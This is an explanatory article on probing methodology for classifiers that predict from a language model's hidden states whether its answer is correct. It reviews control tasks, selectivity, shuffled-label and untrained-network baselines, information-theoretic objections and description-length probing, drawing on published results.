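# Control tasks, selectivity and untrained-network baselines for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct

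## What a correctness probe is and why its score needs a baseline

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. Researchers build these probes partly because a system with early warning of a wrong answer can decline to answer or hand the question to a stronger model. They also use them to study the model itself. If a model's internal activity predicts its success, the model may hold some information about the limits of its own knowledge.

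That second inference is much harder to justify. Hard questions get more wrong answers, so a probe that only detects hard questions will predict failure fairly well, and anyone could make similar predictions by reading the question, without looking inside the model. Distinguishing these cases requires baselines, which are comparison scores from setups that leave out the thing of interest. Several standard baselines come from earlier work that probed language models for grammar, and it is not obvious that they still work when the label is correctness.

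### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is usually a few thousand numbers long. In models that write from left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to and including that token. The state at the last token of a question can therefore carry information about the whole question, but it doesn't depend on the answer, which the model has yet to write.

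Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, sets it out as two separate functions. The original model turns an input $x$ into a hidden state $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$. The probe then maps that state to some property of interest. The original model stays frozen, and training changes only the probe. The commonest probe is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

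Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each of its entries, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ tends to be high for examples with the label "correct" and low for the rest. A one-hidden-layer probe adds a step in between:

$$p = \sigma(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This extra step lets the probe respond to combinations, such as two features that matter only when they occur together. It also lets the probe compute more for itself instead of relying on what the model has already computed, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn about the model.

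When a hidden state has more entries than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its performance on the training examples means very little, so researchers score it on held-out data. The split has to keep related examples on the same side. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that earlier versions of the work split rows at random, which put rows from the same source item in both the training and test data and inflated the results.

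### Scoring a ranking

The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the probe orders five properly. It fails on the pair where the correct answer gets 0.4 and the incorrect one gets 0.6. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

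Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC doesn't reward a probe for always predicting the more common outcome. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts success is 90% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. However, AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks answers, so it doesn't measure whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Researchers measure this property, called calibration, separately, often as expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and actual success rates).

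### Where the labels come from

To label a hidden state, a grader compares the model's answer with a reference and marks it correct or incorrect. The grader may be a simple string match or a second language model. The probe learns to predict the grader's mark, which can differ from whether the answer is correct. Kirin found that with a limit of 224 generated tokens, 60.6% of one model's answers to school maths problems counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of its parseable answers were correct. Many of the original "incorrect" labels were for answers that the token limit had cut off.

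What a probe can detect depends heavily on where in the text its hidden state is taken. At the end of the question, the probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly. By the end of the answer, the hidden state also carries information about the answer, so the probe may be checking it or picking up on hedging, length or format. A probe intended to run before the answer can easily end up running after it. Kirin cut each response to a set of logic puzzles just before its final-answer line, intending a pre-answer test, but an audit later showed that 56% of the parseable responses had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning above the cut.

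### Two probes from 2025

*No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting probe tested on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each question. The model then answered at temperature 0, meaning it always took its most probable next token, and the researchers marked the answer against the reference. Their probe is even simpler than logistic regression. They averaged the hidden states of questions the model got right, averaged those of questions it got wrong, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and a question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

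On held-out TriviaQA questions, AUROC ranged from 0.734 to 0.826 across the six models. Without retraining, the same directions scored 0.732 to 0.880 on questions about which country a city is in. They scored only 0.499 to 0.601 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with one of the six at chance. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the range slightly, to 0.548 to 0.678.

The probe that failed here had learned from trivia, and the models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, which is low enough to suggest that they answered without written working. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on maths problems, again using states from before the model writes anything, and got average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85 depending on the model and how it generated its answers. So states from before the answer do predict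 success at maths, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

Cencerrado and colleagues also ran a comparison that many probing papers leave out. They turned each question into a vector with a separate OpenAI embedding model, which had no access to the model under test, and trained ordinary classifiers on those vectors to predict the same labels. On TriviaQA, the stronger classifier, which used boosted decision trees, scored 0.834 to 0.898 and beat the probe for all six models. The probe's TriviaQA score of about 0.8 therefore gives no reason, on its own, to think that the hidden states add any information beyond the question, though without this comparison it would look as if the model were anticipating its own success.

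They reply that the question-based classifiers generalize poorly. On the city questions, a logistic regression over the embeddings scored 0.663 to 0.710, well below the probe, and they take this as evidence that the hidden states contain a real signal of self-competence. It is some evidence, but a probe that had learned how famous a question's subject is would also generalize well, and fame can be estimated without access to the hidden states. Among the birth-year questions, the confident correct answers they display are about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein.

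The best-known probe of the other kind comes from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and often reach an answer, recheck it and try again. The researchers split each chain into chunks at words like "wait" and "double-check", and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract the intermediate answer from each chunk and grade it. The probe's input was the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's final token. Their search over probe designs allowed a network with one hidden layer, but in many cases it selected a linear probe.

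For an 8-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH (competition problems) and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH transferred well to GSM8K, scoring 0.83, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was above 0.9 on the AIME competition, but that test set had only 25 problems and 104 chunks. The researchers also used the probe to end the reasoning once its score passed a threshold, which cut the generated tokens by about 24% at nearly the same accuracy (88.2% against 88.6%).

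This is a useful tool, but the experiments don't fully support the paper's title. Zhang and colleagues report no shuffled-label, untrained-network or question-only baseline. The MATH test set for the 8-billion-parameter model had 491 problems and 3,380 chunks, about seven per problem, so a probe that detected easy problems without using the reasoning could still order many of the pairs correctly. The token savings don't rule this out, since stopping early on easy problems and late on hard ones would also save tokens.

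### What a high score can mean

Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that scores 87.8 and asks, "Is that a high/low number?" For a correctness probe, the answer depends on which of three explanations for the score one wants to rule out, and all three can be partly true at once.

A high probe score can come from a flawed procedure or luck. Examples include related examples leaking between the training and test sets, labels that track a token limit, a layer chosen because it did best on the test data, and a test set of only 25 problems. The shuffled-label control, which retrains the probe on permuted labels, addresses some of these problems. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a test of whether the score depends on the match between states and labels and not just on label balance or the fitting procedure. The control won't catch labels that track a token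 limit, because they follow a real pattern, even though that pattern isn't correctness.

A probe may also rely on properties of the question, such as its topic, format, length or the fame of the people involved. It may have learned, for example, that the model tends to answer questions about obscure wrestlers incorrectly, and the hidden state may be only a convenient encoding of the text. Three baselines help test this. A question-only predictor measures how well correctness can be predicted from the question's text without the model. An untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how much a probe can extract from an encoding that training has not shaped. A control task, which assigns random labels by a fixed rule over the input, measures how readily the probe itself learns an arbitrary rule.

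Even crude baselines can beat a probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their maths probes with two baselines, one using only weighted word counts and the other only the question's length. The probes usually scored clearly higher, but for one small model the length baseline reached 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68.

The rule a probe learns need not concern the question. In a long chain of thought, a probe can infer how far along a state is and predict the usual success rate at that point. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control tasks to guard against this shortcut. Once the model has answered, the answer text is also available as a cue. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when both had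 to transfer to new data. They argue that a correctness probe should be compared with what can be known without internal access, and that a shuffled task is too weak a baseline. That seems right for claims about hidden knowledge.

Researchers hope a correctness probe detects a signal specific to the model, such as whether it recalled the fact. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) describes the hidden state as a public part, which any model processing the question could have, plus a private part that only this model has. External probes test this split directly by predicting one model's correctness from another model's states. If they do as well as the self-probe, which uses the model's own states, the private part has added nothing that the score can detect.

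Difficulty is partly public and partly private, because it depends on both the question and the model. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found that their probe mostly separated questions the model knows from questions it doesn't. Among several answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65. The probe is therefore not a sharp detector of wrong answers, but these results don't establish whether it detects something private to the model or just which questions are generally easy.

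### Whose confidence

Papers often skip this step when they describe their findings. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trains correctness probes on a forecasting model and describes them as reading its "confidence directly from its internal state". The probes already reach an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, where information about the question is the obvious alternative explanation for the score.

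If a predictor that sees only the question can match a probe's score, the score doesn't show that the probe is reading the model's own judgment of its answer. Good calibration doesn't show this either. An insurer can make well-calibrated predictions of a driver's accidents from age, postcode and type of car, without knowing the driver's opinion of their own driving. The distinction matters for the claim that the model knows when it is wrong, but it may not matter much to someone who only needs a reliable number. Xi and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model to state its probe's scores as its confidence, and cut its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.542 to 0.113.

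Even a signal that is specific to the model may not be a signal of correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models to judge whether their own answers were correct, then examined the cases where that judgement was wrong. Directions fitted to correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model had judged correct above right answers that it had judged wrong. This suggests that such a probe is better described as measuring confidence than as detecting truth.

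The phrase "the model's own confidence" also suggests that the model uses that confidence. A probe is a separate classifier trained after the model, and Belinkov stresses that its success shows a correlation between hidden states and a property, not that the model uses that property to produce its output. None of the baselines above tests whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to intervene by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the model behaves differently. Kirin tried to improve a model's answers by steering it along probe-derived directions, but this didn't work.

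## Control tasks with random labels and the selectivity score

Researchers who probed language models for grammar faced this ambiguity before correctness probes became common. Their probes could label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from hidden states with about 97% accuracy. But the probes had trained on nearly a million labelled words, so their accuracy might have come mostly from those examples rather than from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by training each probe again on the same hidden states with meaningless labels. Stanford NLP's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares the problem to training a classifier to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, which wouldn't show that the camera had learned to recognize them.

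### One random label per word

The method relies on the difference between a word type and its tokens. "Dog" is one type, and each appearance of "dog" in a text is a token. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe receives the hidden state of one token and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun, plural noun or adjective.

To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word type. They drew common tags more often than rare ones, so that the control had roughly the same mix of labels as the real task. Every token of a type then inherited its tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb everywhere. They trained a fresh probe of the same design on the same vectors to predict these tags, tested it on held-out sentences, and computed

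$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

The language model can't have learned the random tags, because they are unrelated to the text it trained on. The probe has to learn them word by word from its own training data. If a probe does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones, its score on the real tags is better evidence about the hidden states.

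A probe can predict random labels in sentences it has never seen because words repeat, and a word has the same label every time it occurs. A probe that learned in training that "dog" is labeled an adverb will get the next "dog" right too, as long as it can tell from the hidden state that the word is "dog". If 97% of the held-out tokens belong to word types that also occur in the training data, a perfect memorizer gets those 97% right, plus a few of the rest by chance. If each token were given its own random label instead, memorizing the training labels would not help, and held-out accuracy would stay at chance.

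Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the probe has to find a word's grammatical parent. In "the dog barked", the parent of "dog" is "barked". For the control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours, with equal probability. Its tokens always attached to themselves, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed random position for each type wouldn't work because a word can't attach to position 12 in a sentence of six words.

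### How much the probes could memorize

The hidden states came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions. It has two layers of hidden states above its word embeddings, which are vectors that represent each word without its context. On the first of these layers, the part-of-speech probes had the following accuracies, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
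|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones. Its extra capacity was enough to memorize an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, though the linear probe also memorized many of them.

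The control task measures how well the probe can do using word identity when nothing else is useful, but not how much the probe relied on word identity when grammatical features were also available. So selectivity doesn't split a score into parts, and it would be wrong to say that the linear probe got 71.2 points from memorizing words and 26.0 from grammar.

The gap between the real and random tasks was much smaller for dependency edges. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on real edges and 82.4 on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on real edges and 93.0 on random ones. These scores aren't comparable with those for part-of-speech tagging, since one of three behaviours is probably easier to memorize than one of 45 tags.

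Hewitt and Liang looked for ways to limit memorization without losing accuracy on grammar. For parts of speech, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was enough. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked especially well for dependency edges. It raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from -0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary tags, but it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Each method worked only in a narrow range of settings, so it had to be tuned to produce a selective probe.

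Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity. It slightly lowered selectivity for the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers, while raising the bilinear probe's from 6.6 to 16.7, compared with 7.9 for the setting the researchers picked by hand. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech and helped some of the dependency probes.

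Dropout's failure makes sense because dropout guards against overfitting, where a probe does well on its training data and poorly on new data. A memorized tag for "dog" still works on new data. Similarly, tuning a correctness probe only on held-out accuracy does not discourage a shortcut that also works on the test set.

The check still detects false positives. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of vectors that steer a language model towards a task, uses probes with 1,024 hidden units to look for task information in the hidden states. On a task about the colours of objects, the probes had top-10 scores of at least 0.82 for all six models, but the control probes matched or beat them every time, scoring 0.882 against 0.824 for one Llama model. On a task about hypernyms (the category a thing belongs to, as "animal" is for "dog"), selectivity reached 0.74 and 0.77 for two Gemma models,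 so the check doesn't reject every powerful probe.

### Comparing layers

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang suggested that this may be because the first layer is closer to the word embeddings, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. If so, the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

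A linear probe on ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 97.2 and a selectivity of 26.0. On the second layer, its accuracy was 0.6 points lower, at 96.6, and its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, at 31.4. The probe had an accuracy of 96.3 and a selectivity of 20.6 on an untrained contextualizer, a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

Part-of-speech accuracy alone barely distinguishes ELMo's second layer from an untrained network. The second layer scores 0.3 points higher with a linear probe, and slightly lower (97.0 to 97.1) with a probe that has a hidden layer. The gap is larger on random tags, where the linear probe's accuracy was 75.7 with the untrained network and 65.2 with the second layer. Word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe that still tags parts of speech accurately there presumably relies on something that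 training added.

That is a reasonable inference, but subtraction can't establish it, and Stanford NLP concedes that the layer result "merely reopens the question". The pattern also isn't uniform, since for dependency edges the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer, at 6.7 against 6.2.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly by training one probe on the word embedding and the hidden state together, and another on the word embedding alone. The difference between the two scores measures what the hidden state adds to the embedding. For coarse part-of-speech tags, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second 0.20. The older method, which scores the hidden state and the embedding separately and subtracts, gave 0.20 and 0.16. The first layer still scored higher, but about half of its lead under the older method had come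 from word identity.

### The control score also depends on the hidden states

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. This is true of the random tags, but to apply them the probe must recognize the word, and it needs the hidden state to do that.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into the difficulty while testing a new kind of probe on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that is placed before the text and gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. They compared this method with logistic regression and with a probe that had hidden layers. When they replaced GPT-2's weights with random ones, the prefix method's accuracy on real tags was 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, so by that standard the method learns almost nothing by itself.

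The control task led to the opposite conclusion. With the trained GPT-2, the prefix method had the highest accuracy on random tags, 74.48%, and the lowest selectivity, 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the probe with hidden layers and 40.81 for logistic regression. The control task was therefore also run on the random GPT-2, where accuracy on random tags fell for all three, to 7.66% for the prefix method, 45.71% for the probe with hidden layers and 35.76% for logistic regression. If the control task measured only the probe's capacity, changing the model's weights should not have affected these scores.

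Li and colleagues are right about this, and the ELMo layer comparison already depended on it. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the hidden states, so it is a fair way to compare probes when the hidden states stay the same. If the hidden states change, control accuracy can fall because the word is harder to read from them, even though the probe's capacity is unchanged. Random weights can raise or lower control accuracy. Word identity became easier to read from ELMo's untrained contextualizer and harder to read from the random GPT-2, probably because the ELMo version kept its trained word embeddings and the GPT-2 version kept no trained weights.

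So a paper should also report both accuracies, not only the difference between them. Logistic regression on the random GPT-2 had a selectivity of 3.08 but was poor at both tasks. A powerful probe on ELMo might have about the same selectivity while being excellent at both.

### Is memorizing a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the idea of choosing probes by selectivity. They argue that part of knowing a language is knowing its words, which people learn by memorizing. The most selective probe is bad at memorizing, so choosing it penalizes a real part of linguistic knowledge.

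They also doubt that random tags resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The ideal solution to the control task needs no learned parameters. It looks up the word's tag in the training data and guesses the most common tag if the word isn't there.

The two groups also interpret the same errors differently. The more powerful probes often tagged "Systems" in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that these probes were combining two features, the word's plural ending and its use in a name, into a distinction the model doesn't represent. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more powerful probes made fewer mistakes overall, so a researcher who uses a weaker probe will misjudge the hidden states more often.

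The point about memorization is somewhat persuasive for grammar, because a hidden state that makes word identity easy to read does help with tagging. It is much less persuasive for correctness, because a probe that memorizes which topics a model fails on has learned this from the grader's labels, and the model itself need not represent it at all.

### No more information than the text

The more radical part of the objection uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a tag $T$ and a hidden state $R$,

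$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's average loss can't fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest one. On this view a researcher should always use the best probe available, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

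They then apply the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that no computation on a variable can add information about something else. The model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so they hold the same amount of information as the sentence, whether or not the model has been trained.

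As a replacement for control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which change the input and leave the labels alone. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ might replace each hidden state with a context-free embedding of the same word. The gain is then

$$\text{gain} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

and measures how much information about the tag disappears when the context does. They estimated it for BERT, a Google language model, against fastText word embeddings in eleven languages. In English, 0.39 bits of uncertainty about the tag remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits out of a total of 3.61. BERT improved on fastText in only five of the eleven languages.

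In Turkish the estimated gain was -0.13 bits. By the theory a gain can't be negative, since the word can in principle be worked out from BERT's vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes couldn't learn to do this from a limited training set, and they call for a proper definition of "ease of extraction". This seems to concede most of the argument. If a powerful probe trained on tens of thousands of labelled words can't extract information that is provably there, probing doesn't measure the amount of information.

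### Usable information

Most of the replies made this argument. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of an encrypted document. It carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, because mutual information sets no limit on the computation used to extract it, including breaking the encryption. Anyone who wants to know the topic would still prefer the plain text. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

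In its place they use a measure from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). One first fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the loss of the best predictor in that family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

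Here $f[R](Y)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ gives to the true label. Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise with processing. A network creates usable information when it turns text into vectors from which a linear probe can read the label, although the total information is unchanged. However, the result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, which the theory doesn't specify.

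Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy within the original framework. They write a probe's loss as

$$H(p,q_\theta) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q_\theta)$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q_\theta$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A low loss can therefore come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has learned the task well. Combined with the data-processing argument, the formula has a further consequence. If every layer holds the same information, $I(T;R)$ is constant, and any difference in loss between layers comes entirely from the last term. Comparing layers then means comparing how hard they make the probe's job.

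Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, because their errors have almost the same form. Their experiments support this only weakly. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They count this as strong agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one criterion gives similarly low correlations. But correlations this low mean that the two criteria will often favour different probes.

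Pimentel later revised the argument. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) define information relative to a learner that has seen a given amount of data. Their measure starts at zero and grows as the learner sees more examples, and processing the input can increase it. With very few examples, a learner given a high-dimensional representation such as BERT's predicted worse than one that ignored the input and used tag frequencies. They accept that a pretrained model would be pointless with unlimited data and computation.

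### Measuring effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction without choosing a probe size by hand. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.32 bits when $p = 0.8$ and 3.32 bits when $p = 0.1$.

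Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message has to cover that cost too. In the online version, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any probe. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on through the dataset. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

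$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ examples. If the hidden states make the label easy to learn, the probe becomes accurate early and the later blocks are cheap. If the probe has to memorize thousands of arbitrary facts, it pays for them along the way. In the variational version, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and weights whose exact values don't matter cost few bits.

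Voita and Titov tested this on the same ELMo control task. On the context-free word embeddings, their probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, while the real ones took 173. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 91.9% accurate on the random tags, which took 515 kilobits, and 97.5% accurate on the real ones, which took 96. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

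Description length was also more stable across probe settings. For the word embeddings, it identified the real task in all ten settings, while accuracy did so in two. This is a clear improvement on selectivity, which can change sign with probe size. Researchers still have to choose a type of probe, as Hewitt and colleagues point out.

The method doesn't require grammatical labels, so it would work for a correctness probe with $K = 2$. The probe's code length would need to be compared with that of a code that uses only the model's overall accuracy. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, that code needs only 0.47 bits per label, so a probe that gets from one bit down to 0.47 is no improvement on it. A short code also wouldn't show that the signal concerns the model. If the model usually answers trivia questions correctly and maths questions incorrectly, a probe can learn this from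 a handful of examples, and the labels will take very few bits to send.

### When the question settles the answer

The information argument is even stronger for correctness than for grammar. Take a model with fixed weights, running at temperature 0. Its answer $M(q)$ then depends only on the prompt $q$. If the reference answer $r(q)$ and the grader $g$ are fixed too, the label is

$$y = g\big(M(q),\, r(q)\big)$$

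which is a function of the question alone. So $H(Y \mid Q) = 0$ and $I(Y;Q) = H(Y)$: the text of the question already contains all the information there is about whether the model will get it right.

The hidden state also contains all of it. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different inputs give different hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the last token's hidden state in standard left-to-right language models. Under ordinary random initialization and training, two different prompts share that state with probability zero. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no two states alike. The theorem holds before training too, so the hidden states of an untrained network, or of a completely different model, also "contain" the first model's correctness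 in this sense. Saying that a hidden state contains this information therefore doesn't distinguish the first model from the others.

The question's text and the model's hidden state differ in how much computation is left to reach the label. In Llama 3.1 8B's first layer, the closest pair of states in that test was only 0.001 apart. That is enough to identify a prompt in principle, but a linear probe with a few thousand examples can't do much with it. The obvious way to get the label from the text is to run the model and grade its answer. By the last token of the question, the model has already done part of this computation. If it has tried to recall a fact, and success or failure shows up as a direction in the hidden state, logistic regression can find that direction. A predictor given only the text would have to work out which facts this particular model can recall.

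Ashuach and colleagues count the success of memory retrieval as part of the private component of a hidden state. With the weights fixed, the question also determines whether retrieval succeeds. Retrieval success is therefore private only in the sense that other models haven't computed it, so it isn't easy to extract from their hidden states.

The advice to use the best possible probe also fails here, at least for studying the model. The best possible predictor from the question would include a copy of the model and an answer key, so it would score perfectly without revealing anything about hidden states. A probe and the question-only predictor it is compared with should therefore both be limited, and in the same way. The comparison by Cencerrado and colleagues doesn't quite do this, because it compares boosted decision trees on question embeddings with a simple difference of averages on hidden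 states. Some of the trees' advantage on TriviaQA may come from the classifier rather than the input. Conditional probing would be fairer, because it compares a probe on the question embedding alone with a probe of the same type on the embedding and hidden state together.

The argument assumes that the model gives the same answer every time, which isn't quite true even at temperature 0. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Rounding errors sometimes changed which token ranked highest, and a long chain of thought could then diverge. In a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME 2024 competition varied across these set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 500 maths problems, the standard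 deviation was 0.94 points. The variation almost disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. The assumption is close enough for short answers, but some labels for long reasoning depend on the hardware.

When a model's answers are sampled randomly, the question determines only the probability of a correct answer. If the model solves a problem in 70% of attempts, its hidden state before the first token can't predict which attempts will succeed. This randomness limits a probe's AUROC to below 1.0, regardless of the quality of the hidden states.

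### Questions don't repeat

The control task is harder to apply to correctness than the arguments about it are. It works for grammar because the same words appear in both the training and test text. In a typical question-answering dataset, each question appears once. If every question gets its own random label, a probe may memorize the training questions, but this won't help with the held-out ones. Its control AUROC will be about 0.5 whatever its capacity, so its selectivity will be roughly its ordinary AUROC minus 0.5. This is equivalent to shuffling the labels example by example, and it doesn't penalize a probe that relies on topic or format.

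Random labels for whole questions do have one use, which is to detect leakage between the training and test sets. When a dataset contains several answers or reasoning steps for each question, all of them can share the question's random label. If a control probe then scores well above 0.5 on the test set, some of the same questions were probably in its training set.

Random labels have to follow something that recurs across questions if the control is to measure memorization as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses a hidden state's position in the chain of thought. In its "origin control", all states at a position share one random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same. Selectivity is the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. Positions recur in every example, so a probe that can read position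 can learn these labels and apply them to new data. Position was chosen on the judgement that it was the most likely shortcut. A probe that relied on the question's topic instead could do badly on this control and therefore look highly selective.

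## Shuffling the correctness labels

Most researchers who test a correctness probe with random labels use a simpler method than a control task. They randomly shuffle the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the training questions, train the same kind of probe on the shuffled labels, and score it on held-out questions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* describes a version that leaves the hidden states and the test labels unchanged. If the model got 70% of the training questions right, a random 70% of them have the label "correct" after the shuffle.

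Memorizing shuffled labels doesn't help a probe on held-out questions, so its expected score on them is chance, as it is with a control task that gives every question its own random label.

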